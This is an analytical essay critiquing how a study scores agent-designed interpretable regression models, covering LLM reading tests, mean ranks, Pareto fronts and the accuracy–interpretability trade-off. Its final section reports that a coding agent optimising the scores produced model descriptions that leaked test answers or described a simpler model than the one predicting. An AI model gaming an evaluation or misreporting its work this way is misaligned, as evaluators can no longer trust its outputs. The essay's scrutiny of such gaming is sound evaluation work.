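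A bigger concern is that a reader could answer correctly out of habit. x₀ has the largest coefficient in every formula with coefficients that Singh and colleagues print for the development tests, such as 3x₀ + 2x₁ + 1.5x₀x₁ and 5 exp(−x₀) + 2x₁. A reader who lists features in numerical order would often rank them correctly without a description. The researchers may have noticed this, because the correct answer to the held-out question about the most influential feature varies from test to test. The pass rate for ranking features was 98% in development and 48% on the held-out tests. A drop is what one would expect if numerical order had helped in development, though the two sets also differ in other ways.

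Round coefficients are also easy to guess. An evaluator that guesses the first coefficient is 3 and ignores the intercept will predict 6 at (2, 0, 0), which is within 0.1 of the ridge model's 5.97. The code for the tests is public, so newer language models may have seen these functions during training. Generating new coefficients like 2.37 for each run would prevent both problems.

Singh and colleagues do not report how well GPT-4o scores without a model description. They state that a high score is impossible unless the description provides the necessary information, which is probably right, but they don't establish how high a score is possible without it. TabPFN's score of 0.17 gives a rough idea. If its description contained nothing useful, GPT-4o gets about 0.17 by guessing. If it contained something useful, guessing probably scores lower. Rescaling the scores so that 0.17 becomes 0 and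 1 stays 1 lowers HingeEBM's score from 0.71 to 0.65, linear regression's from 0.69 to 0.63, and the EBM's from 0.49 to 0.39. The best scores therefore can't be mostly guesswork, but a score below about 0.2 is weak evidence that anyone can read the model.

The conclusions about text classifiers would apply much more directly if somebody ran these tests on real tables with columns such as age or income. Mayne and colleagues used mostly such data. Their predictors were right 64–75% of the time without an explanation, though they did see the model's answer to a similar case.

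Poché and colleagues recommend including more of the cases that a classifier gets wrong. For regression, the examiner can similarly choose inputs where the fitted model's prediction differs from the true rule's output. At (2, 0, 0), the rule gives 6 but the depth-2 tree predicts 0.8, so a reader who has guessed the rule but not read the tree will answer incorrectly.

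## Ranking models by accuracy across many datasets

The procedure's second score is predictive accuracy. On a single dataset, this is simply the model's error on the rows left out of the fitting, usually the root mean squared error (RMSE):

$$\text{RMSE}=\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(y_i-\hat y_i)^2}.$$

Here n is the number of test rows, y is the true outcome and ŷ is the prediction. Combining errors from many datasets is harder because RMSE has the same units as the outcome. An error of 50,000 may be good for house prices in dollars, while an error of 2 is terrible for ratings from 1 to 5. If the two were averaged, a 1% reduction in the house price error, which is 500, would far outweigh any change in the rating error.

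Singh and colleagues remove the units from each outcome by scaling it to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in the training data. But one large error can still dominate an average. Suppose model X has an error of 0.4 on 64 datasets and 30 on the last one, where it extrapolates wildly. Model Y has an error of 0.8 on all 65. X's average error is 0.86, so it looks worse than Y even though its error is half of Y's on 64 of the 65 datasets. Singh and colleagues rank the models instead, to limit the influence of such datasets.

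### From errors to a normalised mean rank

On each dataset, the model with the lowest RMSE gets rank 1, the next gets rank 2, and so on. If r is a model's rank on dataset d, D is the number of datasets and M is the number of models, then

$$R=\frac{1}{D}\sum_{d=1}^{D} r_d,\qquad \text{normalised mean rank}=\frac{R}{M}.$$

The normalised mean rank runs from just above 0 for a model that always wins to 1 for a model that always loses.

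Singh and colleagues used 65 regression datasets, split each 80/20 into training and test rows, and kept at most 1,000 rows and 50 features per dataset. Of the 483 models in the pool, 16 were standard baselines: three linear models, four small trees, two additive models, three rule-based models and four black boxes. The coding agent had designed the other 467. TabPFN was the most accurate baseline, with a normalised mean rank of 0.16, and HingeEBM came close at 0.19.

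The baselines ran with their packages' default settings, which may have reduced the accuracy of some. On TabArena, a public leaderboard for models of tabular data, models perform their best only when researchers combine versions with different settings, according to *Position* (2026), a paper on the evidence behind claims of state-of-the-art performance.

### A model's rank depends on the other models

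Suppose that model A is more accurate than model B on two datasets and less accurate on a third. A's ranks are 1, 1 and 2, which average 1.33, and B's average 1.67. Now add models C and D, which are less accurate than both A and B on the first two datasets but fall between them on the third:

| | Dataset 1 | Dataset 2 | Dataset 3 | Mean rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 4 | 2.00 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1.67 |
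| C | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2.67 |
| D | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3.67 |

B now leads, although neither A's errors nor B's have changed. To see why, note that a model's rank on a dataset is one more than the number of models that beat it there. A's mean rank is therefore

$$R_A = 1+\sum_{j\ne A} p_j,$$

where p_j is the share of datasets on which model j beats A. Every rival has the same weight in this sum, including rivals that nobody would ever choose. C and D each beat A on a third of the datasets and never beat B, so they raise A's mean rank by two thirds and leave B's alone.

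Near-copies can have a much larger effect. Suppose that the pool contains A, B and ten copies of A with tiny changes:

| Models in the pool | A's mean rank | B's mean rank |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1.33 | 1.67 |
| With ten copies slightly less accurate than A | 1.33 | 8.33 |
| With ten copies slightly more accurate than A | 11.33 | 8.33 |

B seems far behind A in the second row and well ahead in the third. The copies' errors could differ from A's only in the fourth decimal place and still change the ranks this much, because a rank counts any difference as a full place.

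This matters for Singh and colleagues' pool because the agent produced its 467 models by repeatedly editing earlier designs, so many of them are probably close relatives. The 16 baselines have very little influence on the ranks. If a baseline lost to the other fifteen on every dataset instead of beating them all, its normalised mean rank would rise by only 15/483, or 0.03. The published ranks therefore mostly show how often a model beats the agent's designs. Ranking each new model against a fixed set of reference models, such as the baselines, would avoid this, because the model's rank would stay the same however many other designs the agent tried.

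### Two very different ranks for linear regression

Linear regression (ordinary least squares) has a normalised mean rank somewhere between 0.60 and 0.82 in Singh and colleagues' main results, but 0.09 in their run with GPT-5.4 as the evaluator. Both figures come from the same 65 datasets, and changing the evaluator does not affect prediction errors.

The pool shrank from 483 models to 103 (the 16 baselines and 87 new designs), but if the researchers scaled the ranks in the same way, this is probably not the whole explanation. A normalised rank of 0.09 among 103 models is a mean rank of about 9.3, so only about eight models would have beaten linear regression on a typical dataset. Even if all of those were new designs, the average new design would have beaten it on fewer than 10% of the datasets. That seems too low, because many of the new designs were penalised linear models, which usually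 predict about as well as ordinary linear regression and often slightly better.

A difference in scaling seems more likely. If Singh and colleagues ranked linear regression only against the other baselines and then divided by 103, a middling rank of 9 would give 0.09, which fits the reported number. They don't explain the scaling, so this is a guess. HingeEBM's rank is also hard to follow. It is 0.19 in the main table, which corresponds to a mean rank of about 92, but 13 in the discussion of GPT-5.4 and within two places of 6.6 in an appendix. These numbers may all be correct for different pools, but readers can't convert one into another without knowing the pools.

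The normalised mean ranks of any M models must average (M + 1)/(2M), which is 0.505 for 103 models. Anyone with the full set of ranks can check this, and a very different average would mean that the ranks and the divisor come from different pools.

### Which datasets to include

Mean rank gives every dataset equal weight, so a dataset that appears three times counts three times. If the third dataset in the example with only A and B appeared three times, A's mean rank would be 1.60 and B's 1.40, so B would lead even though no models had been added.

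Singh and colleagues' list of 65 datasets includes cpu_act three times and house_16H, cpu_small and pol twice each (the two versions of pol have different numbers of columns), so at most 60 of the datasets are distinct. The overlap is probably greater, because the five cpu_act and cpu_small entries all have 8,192 rows and look like the same table with different numbers of columns. A model that suits that table has an advantage in the ranking.

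Ten of the datasets have fewer than 100 rows. The smallest have 47, which leaves nine or ten for testing after an 80/20 split. With so few test rows, a different random split could easily change the models' ranking, but these datasets count as much as the large ones. TabArena reduces this problem by repeating the split. According to *Thinking in Depth* (2026), TabArena's 13 regression datasets have 222 official splits, and models are ranked within each split before their ranks are averaged within each dataset and then across datasets.

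The selection of datasets is also less complete than its description suggests. Singh and colleagues say they used all the regression datasets in TabArena and count seven, but *Position* counts 13. They took the other 58 from the Penn Machine Learning Benchmark, leaving out duplicated artificial datasets. Billa and colleagues found 271 regression datasets in the same collection and kept 137. They removed the artificial ones because many come from exact physics equations, which could favour models good at reproducing such formulas.

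The choice of datasets can change the order even among strong models. *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) presents a neural network for tables and compares it with TabFM, a similar model from Google. TabFM has the better average rank across all 51 TabArena datasets (12.3 against 17.7), but TabAbax has the better average rank on the 13 regression datasets (10.1 against 10.8).

Singh and colleagues checked whether their ranks carried over to new data. They tested 103 of the agent's models from one run, along with the 16 baselines, on 16 more datasets. For the 41 models they could match between the two evaluations, the two sets of ranks had a correlation of 0.78. If the models were independent, the 95% interval would run from about 0.62 to 0.88, but their designs are related, so the real uncertainty is larger.

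This is decent evidence that models which did well on the original datasets tend to do well elsewhere, but weaker evidence about which model is best. The best-ranked of the agent's models on the new datasets was a version of SmartAdditive, but the version in the main table has a normalised mean rank of 0.62 on the original datasets, far behind HingeEBM's 0.19. The two versions may differ enough to explain this. If the same limit of 1,000 rows applied, the check also doesn't cover large datasets, even though the largest of the 16, a table of delays in Zurich, has more than five million rows.

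### How much better one model is

Ranks don't reflect the size of the differences between models' errors, which limits the effect of extreme errors but loses useful information. If no other model falls between them, two models are one place apart whether their errors are 0.500 and 0.501 or 0.5 and 5.

TabArena therefore also reports "improvability", which Grinsztajn and colleagues define for one dataset as

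$$\frac{\text{err}-\text{best err}}{\text{err}}\times 100\%,$$

where "best err" is the lowest error that any model reached. The score is the average over all datasets. It still depends on the pool, because a new winner raises everyone else's score, but adding any number of mediocre models has no effect.

The October 2026 TabArena results that Cheng and colleagues report show this difference. TabFM and another neural network, Causilo, had the same average rank of 12.3 among 99 methods, but TabFM's improvability was 6.57% and Causilo's was 9.07%, so Causilo tended to be further behind the best model.

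Otte, Franke and Hutter (2026), in *Improving Neural Symbolic Regression with a Diverse Prior and Post-Training Alignment*, report both mean ranks and improvability for methods that search for equations. When they train their own model, they also use a score based on RMSE divided by the outcome's standard deviation:

$$\frac{1}{1+\text{RMSE}/\sigma_y}.$$

This score is 1 for perfect predictions and approaches 0 as the error grows, so one very bad result can't dominate an average. In the example at the start of this section, X would average 0.70 and Y 0.56, which puts them in a sensible order. The score doesn't depend on the pool, so it would be a good addition to a table of mean ranks.

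### Elo ratings on TabArena

TabArena's main score is an Elo rating, a system best known from chess. *TabArena* (2025), the paper that introduced the leaderboard, explains that ratings predict how often one model will beat another. For models with ratings E_A and E_B, the expected share of wins for A is

$$\frac{1}{1+10^{(E_B-E_A)/400}}.$$

A lead of 400 points corresponds to ten wins for every loss, or 91%. Only the differences between ratings matter, as *TILE* (2026) points out in its own use of TabArena's method, so somebody has to fix the scale. TabArena gives a random forest with default settings a rating of 1000. These are some of the ratings in October 2026, from Cheng and colleagues:

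| Model | Elo | 95% interval | Average rank out of 99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabFM | 1,781 | 1,683–1,883 | 12.3 |
| Causilo | 1,780 | 1,731–1,861 | 12.3 |
| TabPFN-2.6 | 1,577 | 1,540–1,631 | 24.2 |
| LightGBM (boosted trees, tuned and combined) | 1,411 | 1,384–1,437 | 38.7 |

TabPFN-2.6 is newer than the version in Singh and colleagues' study, and TabPFN-3.5 is now well above it on the leaderboard. The intervals come from recalculating the ratings on random resamples of the datasets. The intervals for TabFM and Causilo are wide, so the order at the top is very uncertain even with 51 datasets.

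Elo doesn't avoid the problem of the pool. When every pair of models is compared on the same datasets, the fitted ratings order the models by total wins, which gives the same order as mean rank. In the example with four models, B would have a higher Elo rating than A. *Lost in Aggregation* (Tschalzev, Lüdtke and colleagues, 2026) reports that Elo, average rank and win rate gave nearly identical orders for 27 models on TabArena.

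They also tested what these scores reward by adding imaginary models to the leaderboard. A model that came sixth on every dataset could take first place in both Elo and average rank, because every real model did badly on enough datasets to average worse than sixth. A model that came first on more than half of the datasets and last on the others ranked outside the top ten on four of the five main scores. Rewarding consistency suits somebody who needs one reliable default, but it hides models that are best for particular kinds of data.

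As an alternative, Tschalzev and colleagues count the datasets on which each model alone performs best, after allowing for chance differences between splits. Nine of the 27 models did so on at least one dataset. The count could also reveal near-copies, since a slightly altered copy of the best model would get a high average rank but rarely be the only model at the top.

### Testing whether a difference could be chance

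Demšar (2006), in *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets*, described what became the usual way to test differences in mean rank. The examiner first uses the Friedman test to check whether the mean ranks differ more than they would if the order on each dataset were random. If they do, the Nemenyi test treats two models as different when their mean ranks are at least this far apart:

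$$CD=q\sqrt{\frac{M(M+1)}{6D}}.$$

q grows with the number of models because there are more pairs to compare. For nine models on 137 datasets, q is about 3.10 at the 5% level, so the gap must be at least 1.03 places.

The same formula gives a rough idea of how precise Singh and colleagues' ranks are. With 483 models and 65 datasets, the square root is 24.5. Even for a single pair chosen in advance, where q is 1.96, two models would have to be 48 places apart, or 0.10 on the normalised scale, for the difference to be significant. TabPFN and HingeEBM are only 0.03 apart. The formula assumes every order is equally likely, which can't be true of a pool full of related designs, so the real threshold could be quite different.

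Benavoli, Corani and Mangili (2016) object to this kind of test in *Should We Really Use Post-Hoc Tests Based on Mean-Ranks?* The difference between A's and B's mean ranks depends on which other models are in the pool, so it can be significant in one pool and not in another. They recommend tests that use only the two models being compared. The simplest is the sign test, which counts wins. To meet the 5% threshold, one model has to win on at least 41 of 65 independent datasets, or 13 of 16. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test also accounts for the size of each win. It ranks the differences between the two models' scores by size, then compares the sum of the ranks for A's wins with the sum for B's.

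In *An Approach to Multiple Comparison Benchmark Evaluations that is Stable Under Manipulation of the Comparate Set*, Ismail-Fawaz, Dempster and colleagues (2023) propose a grid with one cell per pair of models. Each cell contains the average difference in accuracy, the numbers of wins, ties and losses, and the result of a Wilcoxon test. Adding another model adds a row or column but leaves the existing cells unchanged.

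Pairwise tests still overcount repeated datasets. Three copies of cpu_act give the winner three wins, although the copies are closer to one piece of evidence. A statistically significant difference can also be too small to matter. In Krishnamoorthy (2026), *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data*, the EBM's lead across 40 classification datasets was significant but small, and the EBM needed much larger tables of values than the compact models it beat.

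### Interpretable models on 216 datasets

Billa and colleagues provide the best evidence on whether interpretable models have a stable order of accuracy. They compared nine regression methods on 137 datasets and seven classification methods on 79, and tuned each method for each dataset. They split each dataset in four ways and took the median score.

In regression, the EBM ranked highest in the mean-rank test, in a group of its own. Symbolic regression (which searches for an equation), an additive neural network called IGANN and polynomial regression with a lasso penalty formed the next group. Decision trees, k-nearest neighbours and the plain linear models came last. The order stayed largely the same when the researchers changed the distribution of outcomes between training and testing, although decision trees and polynomial regression fell in the ranking.

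The Wilcoxon test supported most of this order but showed no significant difference between the EBM and symbolic regression. Billa and colleagues explain that this test uses the actual scores, so a method can win consistently by margins too small to be significant. The choice of methods compared may also have contributed, since the EBM's mean rank depends partly on how often it beat the other seven methods. It is safer to conclude that both methods are very accurate than that the EBM is better.

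The regression rankings also depended on the data. Linear models did worse when the relationships were curved, and k-nearest neighbours did worse when there were many features relative to the number of rows. Symbolic regression did especially well on small datasets but relatively worse on larger ones, apparently because its bias towards short equations kept it from fitting finer patterns. A limit of 1,000 rows, like the one Singh and colleagues used, could therefore favour some model classes over others.

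In classification, the EBM was slightly ahead and Naive Bayes, a simple probability model, was clearly behind. The other methods overlapped too much to rank. The smaller number of datasets is unlikely to be the main reason, because the Nemenyi threshold for seven methods on 79 datasets is 1.01 places, almost the same as in regression. Billa and colleagues also tried a score based on predicted probabilities but still found no stable order.

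They then trained a random forest to predict the difference in accuracy between two methods from properties of the dataset, such as its size and how linear it was. This worked for most pairs of regression methods, but for classification it rarely did better than always predicting the average difference. If someone extends the readability tests to classifiers, the accuracy ranking will therefore probably depend heavily on which datasets they choose.

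## Combining interpretability and accuracy on a Pareto chart

Each model class now has two numbers: a normalised mean rank r, where lower is better, and an agent interpretability score s, where higher is better. A chart with r on one axis and s on the other has one point per class. Some choices between points need no judgement. If A predicts at least as well as B, is at least as readable, and is better on one of the two, then nobody who cares only about these two numbers has a reason to pick B. In that case A dominates B:

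$$r_A \le r_B \quad\text{and}\quad s_A \ge s_B, \quad\text{with at least one inequality strict.}$$

The Pareto front consists of the models that no other model in the pool dominates.

### The front among eleven models

Singh and colleagues publish the coordinates of ten of the coding agent's designs. This table adds TabPFN, the most accurate baseline:

| Model | Rank | Score | Dominated by |
|---|---|---|---|
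| TabPFN | 0.16 | 0.17 | – |
| HingeEBM | 0.19 | 0.71 | – |
| DistilledTreeBlendAtlas | 0.25 | 0.71 | HingeEBM |
| DualPathSparseSymbolic | 0.29 | 0.71 | HingeEBM |
| HybridGAM | 0.29 | 0.68 | HingeEBM |
| TeacherStudentRuleSpline | 0.36 | 0.80 | – |
| SparseSignedBasisPursuit | 0.48 | 0.76 | TeacherStudentRuleSpline |
| HingeGAM | 0.49 | 0.78 | TeacherStudentRuleSpline |
| WinsorizedSparseOLS | 0.58 | 0.73 | TeacherStudentRuleSpline |
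| TinyDTDepth2 | 0.59 | 0.71 | Both of the above |
| SmartAdditive | 0.62 | 0.73 | TeacherStudentRuleSpline |

A reader can find the front by hand by going down the list from the best rank to the worst and keeping each model that scores higher than every earlier one. TabPFN stays because it comes first. HingeEBM then raises the best score to 0.71, and TeacherStudentRuleSpline raises it to 0.80, which no later model exceeds.

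Which models are on the Pareto front depends slightly on rounding. A score of 0.71 on 157 questions can mean 111 or 112 correct answers. If DistilledTreeBlendAtlas got 112 and HingeEBM got 111, DistilledTreeBlendAtlas would also be on the front.

Singh and colleagues describe the ten designs as spanning the frontier, but when values are rounded to two decimals, two of the designs dominate the other eight. Those eight can still be useful, because the chart leaves out a lot. For example, TinyDTDepth2 is a tree with four leaves that a person can check quickly, whereas HingeEBM and TeacherStudentRuleSpline both predict with components that their printed descriptions omit.

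Mean ranks depend on the pool, so adding a new model can move an existing one onto or off the front even if it hasn't changed. Points from separate pools also shouldn't be plotted on one chart. In the run that used GPT-5.4 as the evaluator, a design called WinsorElasticNet had a rank of 0.09 and a score of 0.73. It would appear to dominate eight of the eleven models on the chart above, but its rank is on a different scale.

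### The dominated area

To compare two whole sets of models, for example before and after a run of the coding agent, it helps to reduce a front to one number. The usual choice is the area that the front dominates, also called the hypervolume. It needs a reference point that represents the worst possible result, here a rank of 1 and a score of 0. Each model then covers the rectangle between its own point and the reference point, and the dominated area is the area of all the rectangles together, counting overlaps once:

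$$0.03\times0.17 + 0.17\times0.71 + 0.64\times0.80 \approx 0.64.$$

The first term covers ranks from 0.16 to 0.19, where only TabPFN is good enough. The second covers ranks from 0.19 to 0.36, where HingeEBM has the best score, and the third covers the rest.

The number is the share of random requests that at least one of the eleven models would satisfy. Each request asks for a model with a rank no worse than one random number between 0 and 1 and a score no lower than another. Together, the eleven models would satisfy about 64% of these requests, and HingeEBM alone would satisfy 58%.

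Some of those requests are unrealistic. Few people would want a model with a rank of 0.95, but such requests count as much as any others. The area also depends on the reference point. TabPFN adds only 0.005 to the area, and it would add nothing if the bottom of the scale were 0.17, a rough upper estimate of what GPT-4o can score by guessing. Because the area uses the best score at each rank, lucky scores raise it, so it tends to grow with the number of models tried even if none of the new ones is really better.

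### Drawing the front with its uncertainty

The chart looks more exact than it is, because the published numbers are just about compatible with a front that consists of HingeEBM alone. TeacherStudentRuleSpline scores 0.09 higher than HingeEBM. If the two scores are independent, the standard error of that difference is 0.048, and the 95% interval runs from just below zero to 0.18. TabPFN is ahead of HingeEBM by 0.03 in rank, well below the 0.10 that the previous section gave as a rough threshold for significance.

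The front could also be longer. HingeGAM scores 0.78 and would join the front if it were really more readable than TeacherStudentRuleSpline. Again assuming independence, and with no other information about the two models, the chance of that is about one in three. For SparseSignedBasisPursuit, which scores 0.76, the chance is about one in five.

With the result for every question and dataset, an examiner can estimate these chances properly:

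1. Draw datasets at random with replacement, keeping copies of the same table together, and average each model's ranks over the sample.
2. Draw groups of related questions in the same way, using the same sample for every model to keep the advantage of paired comparisons, and recalculate the scores.
3. Find the front, repeat the whole process a thousand times, and record how often each model is on it.

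The chart can then have error bars in both directions and darker points for models that are on the front more often.

A simpler option is to draw several fronts. *Contemporary Symbolic Regression Methods and their Relative Performance* (La Cava, Orzechowski and colleagues, 2021) uses lines and colours to show successive fronts, and marks 95% intervals on both axes. The second front consists of the models that no other model dominates once the first front is removed. Among the eleven models, these are DistilledTreeBlendAtlas, SparseSignedBasisPursuit and HingeGAM, the near misses that a reader should know about.

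### Choosing one model

A front narrows the choice but doesn't make it. One way to finish is to add the two scores with a weight w on interpretability:

$$U = w\,s + (1-w)(1-r).$$

The weight then decides the winner:

| Weight on interpretability | TabPFN | HingeEBM | TeacherStudentRuleSpline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | **0.813** | 0.806 | 0.646 |
| 0.50 | 0.505 | **0.760** | 0.720 |
| 0.70 | 0.371 | 0.740 | **0.752** |

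Setting the formulas for two models equal gives the exact weight at which their order switches. TabPFN scores highest below w = 0.053, HingeEBM from there to 0.654, and TeacherStudentRuleSpline above that. HingeEBM is therefore a fairly safe choice for anyone unsure of the weight. Equal weights are less neutral than they sound, because they treat ten percentage points of test questions as worth the same as a tenth of the ranking, for no particular reason.

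Rescaling doesn't solve this. A common method is to rescale each axis so that the worst model in the pool gets 0 and the best gets 1. With all eleven models and equal weights, HingeEBM wins by 0.90 to 0.78. Without TabPFN, the scores cover a much narrower range, from 0.68 to 0.80, so the same gap of 0.09 counts for far more. TeacherStudentRuleSpline then wins by 0.80 to 0.63, even though the only change was removing a losing model.

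A weighted sum can also miss good compromises. For example, no model in the table dominates a hypothetical model with a rank of 0.30 and a score of 0.73. But HingeEBM has a better weighted sum for every weight below 0.85, and TeacherStudentRuleSpline has a better one for every weight above 0.46, so no weight ranks the hypothetical model first.

Otte and colleagues apply the weight, λ, during training. Their neural network proposes equations for a dataset, and its reward is the quality of the fit minus λ times the size of the equation. They write that the right λ depends on how much accuracy a user will give up for a smaller equation, so they train three versions with different values. On a recent benchmark of equation-finding methods, all three versions and only two other methods are on the Pareto front of accuracy against size.

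An alternative to weighting is to set a minimum interpretability score and take the most accurate model that reaches it. A minimum of 0.70 selects HingeEBM, and 0.75 selects TeacherStudentRuleSpline. This rule is easier to explain than a weight, and it can select the compromise model that the weighted sum missed. However, it ignores how close a model is to the minimum. HingeEBM passes 0.70 by one or two questions, and raising the minimum to 0.72 would replace it with a model that is 0.17 worse in rank. If the minimum is a real requirement, it is safer to apply it to the lower end of the score's 95% interval. That is about 0.64 for HingeEBM and 0.74 for TeacherStudentRuleSpline, so only TeacherStudentRuleSpline passes a minimum of 0.70.

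For most purposes, I expect a minimum to work better than a weight, because people can look at a description that scores 0.70 and decide whether it is good enough.

### Earlier charts for equation-finding methods

Researchers in symbolic regression have drawn similar charts for years, using the size of the equation instead of a reading test. La Cava and colleagues created SRBench, a public benchmark, and used it to compare 14 symbolic regression methods with 7 other machine-learning methods. They ran each method ten times on each of 122 datasets with no known formula. They measured size by counting the operators, features and constants in each fitted model. Their chart plots the rank for accuracy against the rank for size, and Operon, GP-GOMEA and DSR form the Pareto front. Operon was the most accurate of the 21 methods, and DSR produced some of the smallest equations.

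Ranking the sizes has the same drawback as ranking the errors. Most of the top symbolic regression models were ten to a thousand times smaller than the tree ensembles, but on a rank axis a thousandfold difference can appear as a difference of one place.

La Cava and colleagues also warn that a simple model can be uninterpretable or wrong, and their second experiment supports this. They tested whether each method could recover the known equations used to generate 130 datasets. Operon often found the wrong equation despite near-perfect accuracy on the test data. AIFeynman recovered 53% of the equations from physics lectures when the data had no noise, about twice as many as the next best method, although it had done poorly on the first group of datasets. A good position on the chart is therefore weak evidence that a model matches the true relationship.

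*Call for Action* (Imai Aldeia, Cranmer and colleagues, 2025) updated the benchmark to 25 methods, 24 datasets and 30 runs per dataset. The researchers objected to summarising the results in one overall ranking. No method did best on every dataset, and some methods with poor overall results were the best on particular ones. For each of 12 datasets from science, the researchers drew a separate Pareto front and marked the position of the accepted equation. Almost no method found an equation both smaller and more accurate than the accepted one.

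Several did find larger equations that fitted better, but a better fit isn't always an improvement. Hubble's data on the distances and speeds of galaxies has only 32 rows, and about eight of those are for testing. Imai Aldeia and colleagues think that when a more complex equation fits such noisy data better, it is often fitting the noise. A small test set is therefore a reason to be more suspicious of the most accurate equations on a front.

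A 2022 competition, described in *Interpretable Symbolic Regression for Data Science* (De Franca, Virgolin and colleagues, 2023), tried to measure interpretability more directly. Competing methods produced equations to forecast COVID-19 cases, hospitalisations and deaths in New York State, and an infectious-disease expert rated her trust in each model from 1 to 5. The final score was the harmonic mean of accuracy, simplicity and trust, which falls sharply if any of the three is low. A method called uDSR won with a fairly simple linear model that contained one interaction.

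The trust rating is valuable because it comes from an expert, but it isn't independent of the other two scores. The expert saw each model's accuracy, simplicity score and method name before rating it, so accuracy and simplicity may have counted twice. She was also the only rater and one of the paper's authors. The journal version, *SRBench++* (de Franca, Virgolin and colleagues, 2024), adds that such ratings reflect a single point in time and that other researchers can't easily reproduce them when methods change.

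They also give an example of why size isn't enough to measure interpretability. The expression f(g(h(x))) has four nodes and f(x) + h(x)·g(x) has eight, but the longer one can be easier to reason about because its parts aren't nested. Reading tests have an advantage over size here, because a question about the nested expression would be harder to answer if nesting is a problem.

All these comparisons place finished methods on a chart. *Multi-objective optimisation* considers both accuracy and interpretability during the search for a model. *Multi-Objective Optimization of Performance and Interpretability of Tabular Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2023), for example, treats them as joint goals. The coding agent of Singh and colleagues similarly uses both scores to decide what to try next.

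### Whether accuracy and interpretability conflict in general

Singh and colleagues see a clear trade-off among their baselines, since the most readable ones predict much less accurately than TabPFN. Every Pareto front slopes this way by definition, because a model that is both less accurate and less readable than another is left off it, so the slope alone doesn't prove a general conflict. The size of each step along the front is more informative. Moving from TabPFN to HingeEBM worsens the accuracy rank by 0.03 and raises the interpretability score by 0.54, whereas moving from HingeEBM to TeacherStudentRuleSpline worsens the rank by 0.17 and raises the score by 0.09.

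In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily trade off. She criticises a well-known diagram from DARPA, the US defence research agency, that shows accuracy falling smoothly as models become easier to explain, and notes that it isn't based on data. She thinks such a smooth trade-off is unusual when the features are meaningful, and that believing in it discourages researchers from trying to build interpretable models. She allows that some applications might need a black box.

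Requiring a model to be readable can't improve accuracy for someone who could find the best possible model, because a search over all models includes the readable ones. But the requirement doesn't necessarily reduce accuracy either, and with limited data it can improve predictions by preventing a model from fitting noise. The disagreement is therefore about how much accuracy is usually lost, which only experiments can settle.

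Much of the evidence supports Rudin. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites Hand's finding that simple models often achieve more than 90% of the predictive power of complex ones on a standard collection of datasets. Billa and colleagues report that Kruschel and colleagues found strong evidence against the trade-off, but in a comparison that concentrated on additive models, left out other kinds of interpretable model and used a narrow selection of datasets. On SRBench, Operon produced far smaller models than XGBoost and LightGBM, two popular versions of gradient-boosted trees, and was significantly more accurate.

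The SRBench result is less impressive than it looks. Imai Aldeia and colleagues note that half of the datasets without a known formula were variations on the Friedman functions, a family of artificial functions, and that this biased the results. Smooth artificial functions favour methods that search for equations. The comparison also predates TabPFN. HingeEBM can't settle the question either, because its description omits part of the model.

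The evidence shows that a readable model need not be much less accurate than a complex one, though it may still lose some accuracy on a new dataset. *General Pitfalls* recommends measuring this loss by starting with a linear model or a small tree, moving to an additive model and then to something more complex, and checking how much accuracy each step adds. The effort is small compared with the consequences of choosing the wrong kind of model for an important decision.

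### One point, two sets of fitted models

For the symbolic regression charts, researchers measure the accuracy and size of the same fitted equations. In the study by Singh and colleagues, the interpretability score comes from fits to small artificial datasets, and the accuracy rank comes from fits to other, mostly real datasets. Each point therefore describes a class of models, and there may be no single fitted model with both that score and that rank.

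A class's point can be in the best corner of the chart even if none of its fitted models is both readable and good at complicated data. In an extreme case, a class could fit a linear equation when the data are nearly linear and a random forest when they aren't. It would get a high interpretability score on simple artificial data, where it would print the equation, and a good accuracy rank on complicated real data, where it would use the forest.

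Real designs can have a milder version of this problem. SmartAdditive prints a feature's effect as a single coefficient if a straight line explains more than 90% of the variation in its curve, and as a table of steps otherwise. Singh and colleagues show an example with four features, where the description has two coefficients and one table. On a real dataset with 50 features, SmartAdditive could print dozens of tables. WinsorizedSparseOLS never uses more than eight features and TinyDTDepth2 never has more than four leaves, so their scores should carry over to real data much better.

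Somebody who intends to use a particular fitted model should therefore test that model:

1. Fit the model to the real training data and save its printed description.
2. Write questions about predictions, changes and target values, using rows left out of the fitting as inputs. Run the fitted model to get the answers, since nobody knows the true rule.
3. Replace meaningful column names with neutral ones, and ask the questions both with and without the description.
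4. Measure the prediction error on the same left-out rows.

Repeating the process with a few different training samples would show whether the description stays readable when the data change.

The same approach could produce a better chart for whole classes. Asking 40 questions about each of the 65 fitted models in a class would take 2,600 calls, which would cost about $13 with GPT-4o, or more for classes with long descriptions. Each dataset would then have its own front, as in the charts of Imai Aldeia and colleagues, and a class that is readable only where it predicts badly would no longer look good on both axes. Within a single dataset, the accuracy axis can also show RMSE instead of rank, so adding another model doesn't move the existing points.

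## When models are built to score well

A coding agent designed 467 of the 483 models in Singh and colleagues' main pool, and it saw both scores as it worked. This makes a high score harder to interpret. If nobody has adjusted a model to the test, a description that lets an evaluator answer 70% of the questions correctly is probably fairly clear. An agent that knows the test may write a description that scores 70% for some other reason. In this study, some descriptions included answers to the test questions, and others described a simpler model than the one making the predictions.

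### The search loop

The researchers used autoresearch, a method popularised in 2026 by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual setup, in which a coding agent gets a dataset, an evaluation script and one file it may edit. The agent changes the code, measures the result, keeps the change if the score has improved, and repeats the process without supervision.

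In Singh and colleagues' version, the file holds one Python class with the usual `fit`, `predict` and `__str__` methods. Each round goes roughly like this:

1. The agent looks at the earlier results and edits the class.
2. One evaluation calculates the interpretability score, with GPT-4o answering the 43 development questions.
3. The other ranks the class's errors on the 65 accuracy datasets.
4. The agent records both results and starts on the next version.

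Six of the nine main runs used Claude Code and three used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, at various levels of reasoning effort. The shortest run tried 42 designs and the longest 165. The nine runs tried 627 designs in total, of which 467 are in the main pool. The reading tests took about 33,600 calls to GPT-4o and 35 million tokens, or roughly $160 at the rate used earlier.

### Picking the best of several hundred

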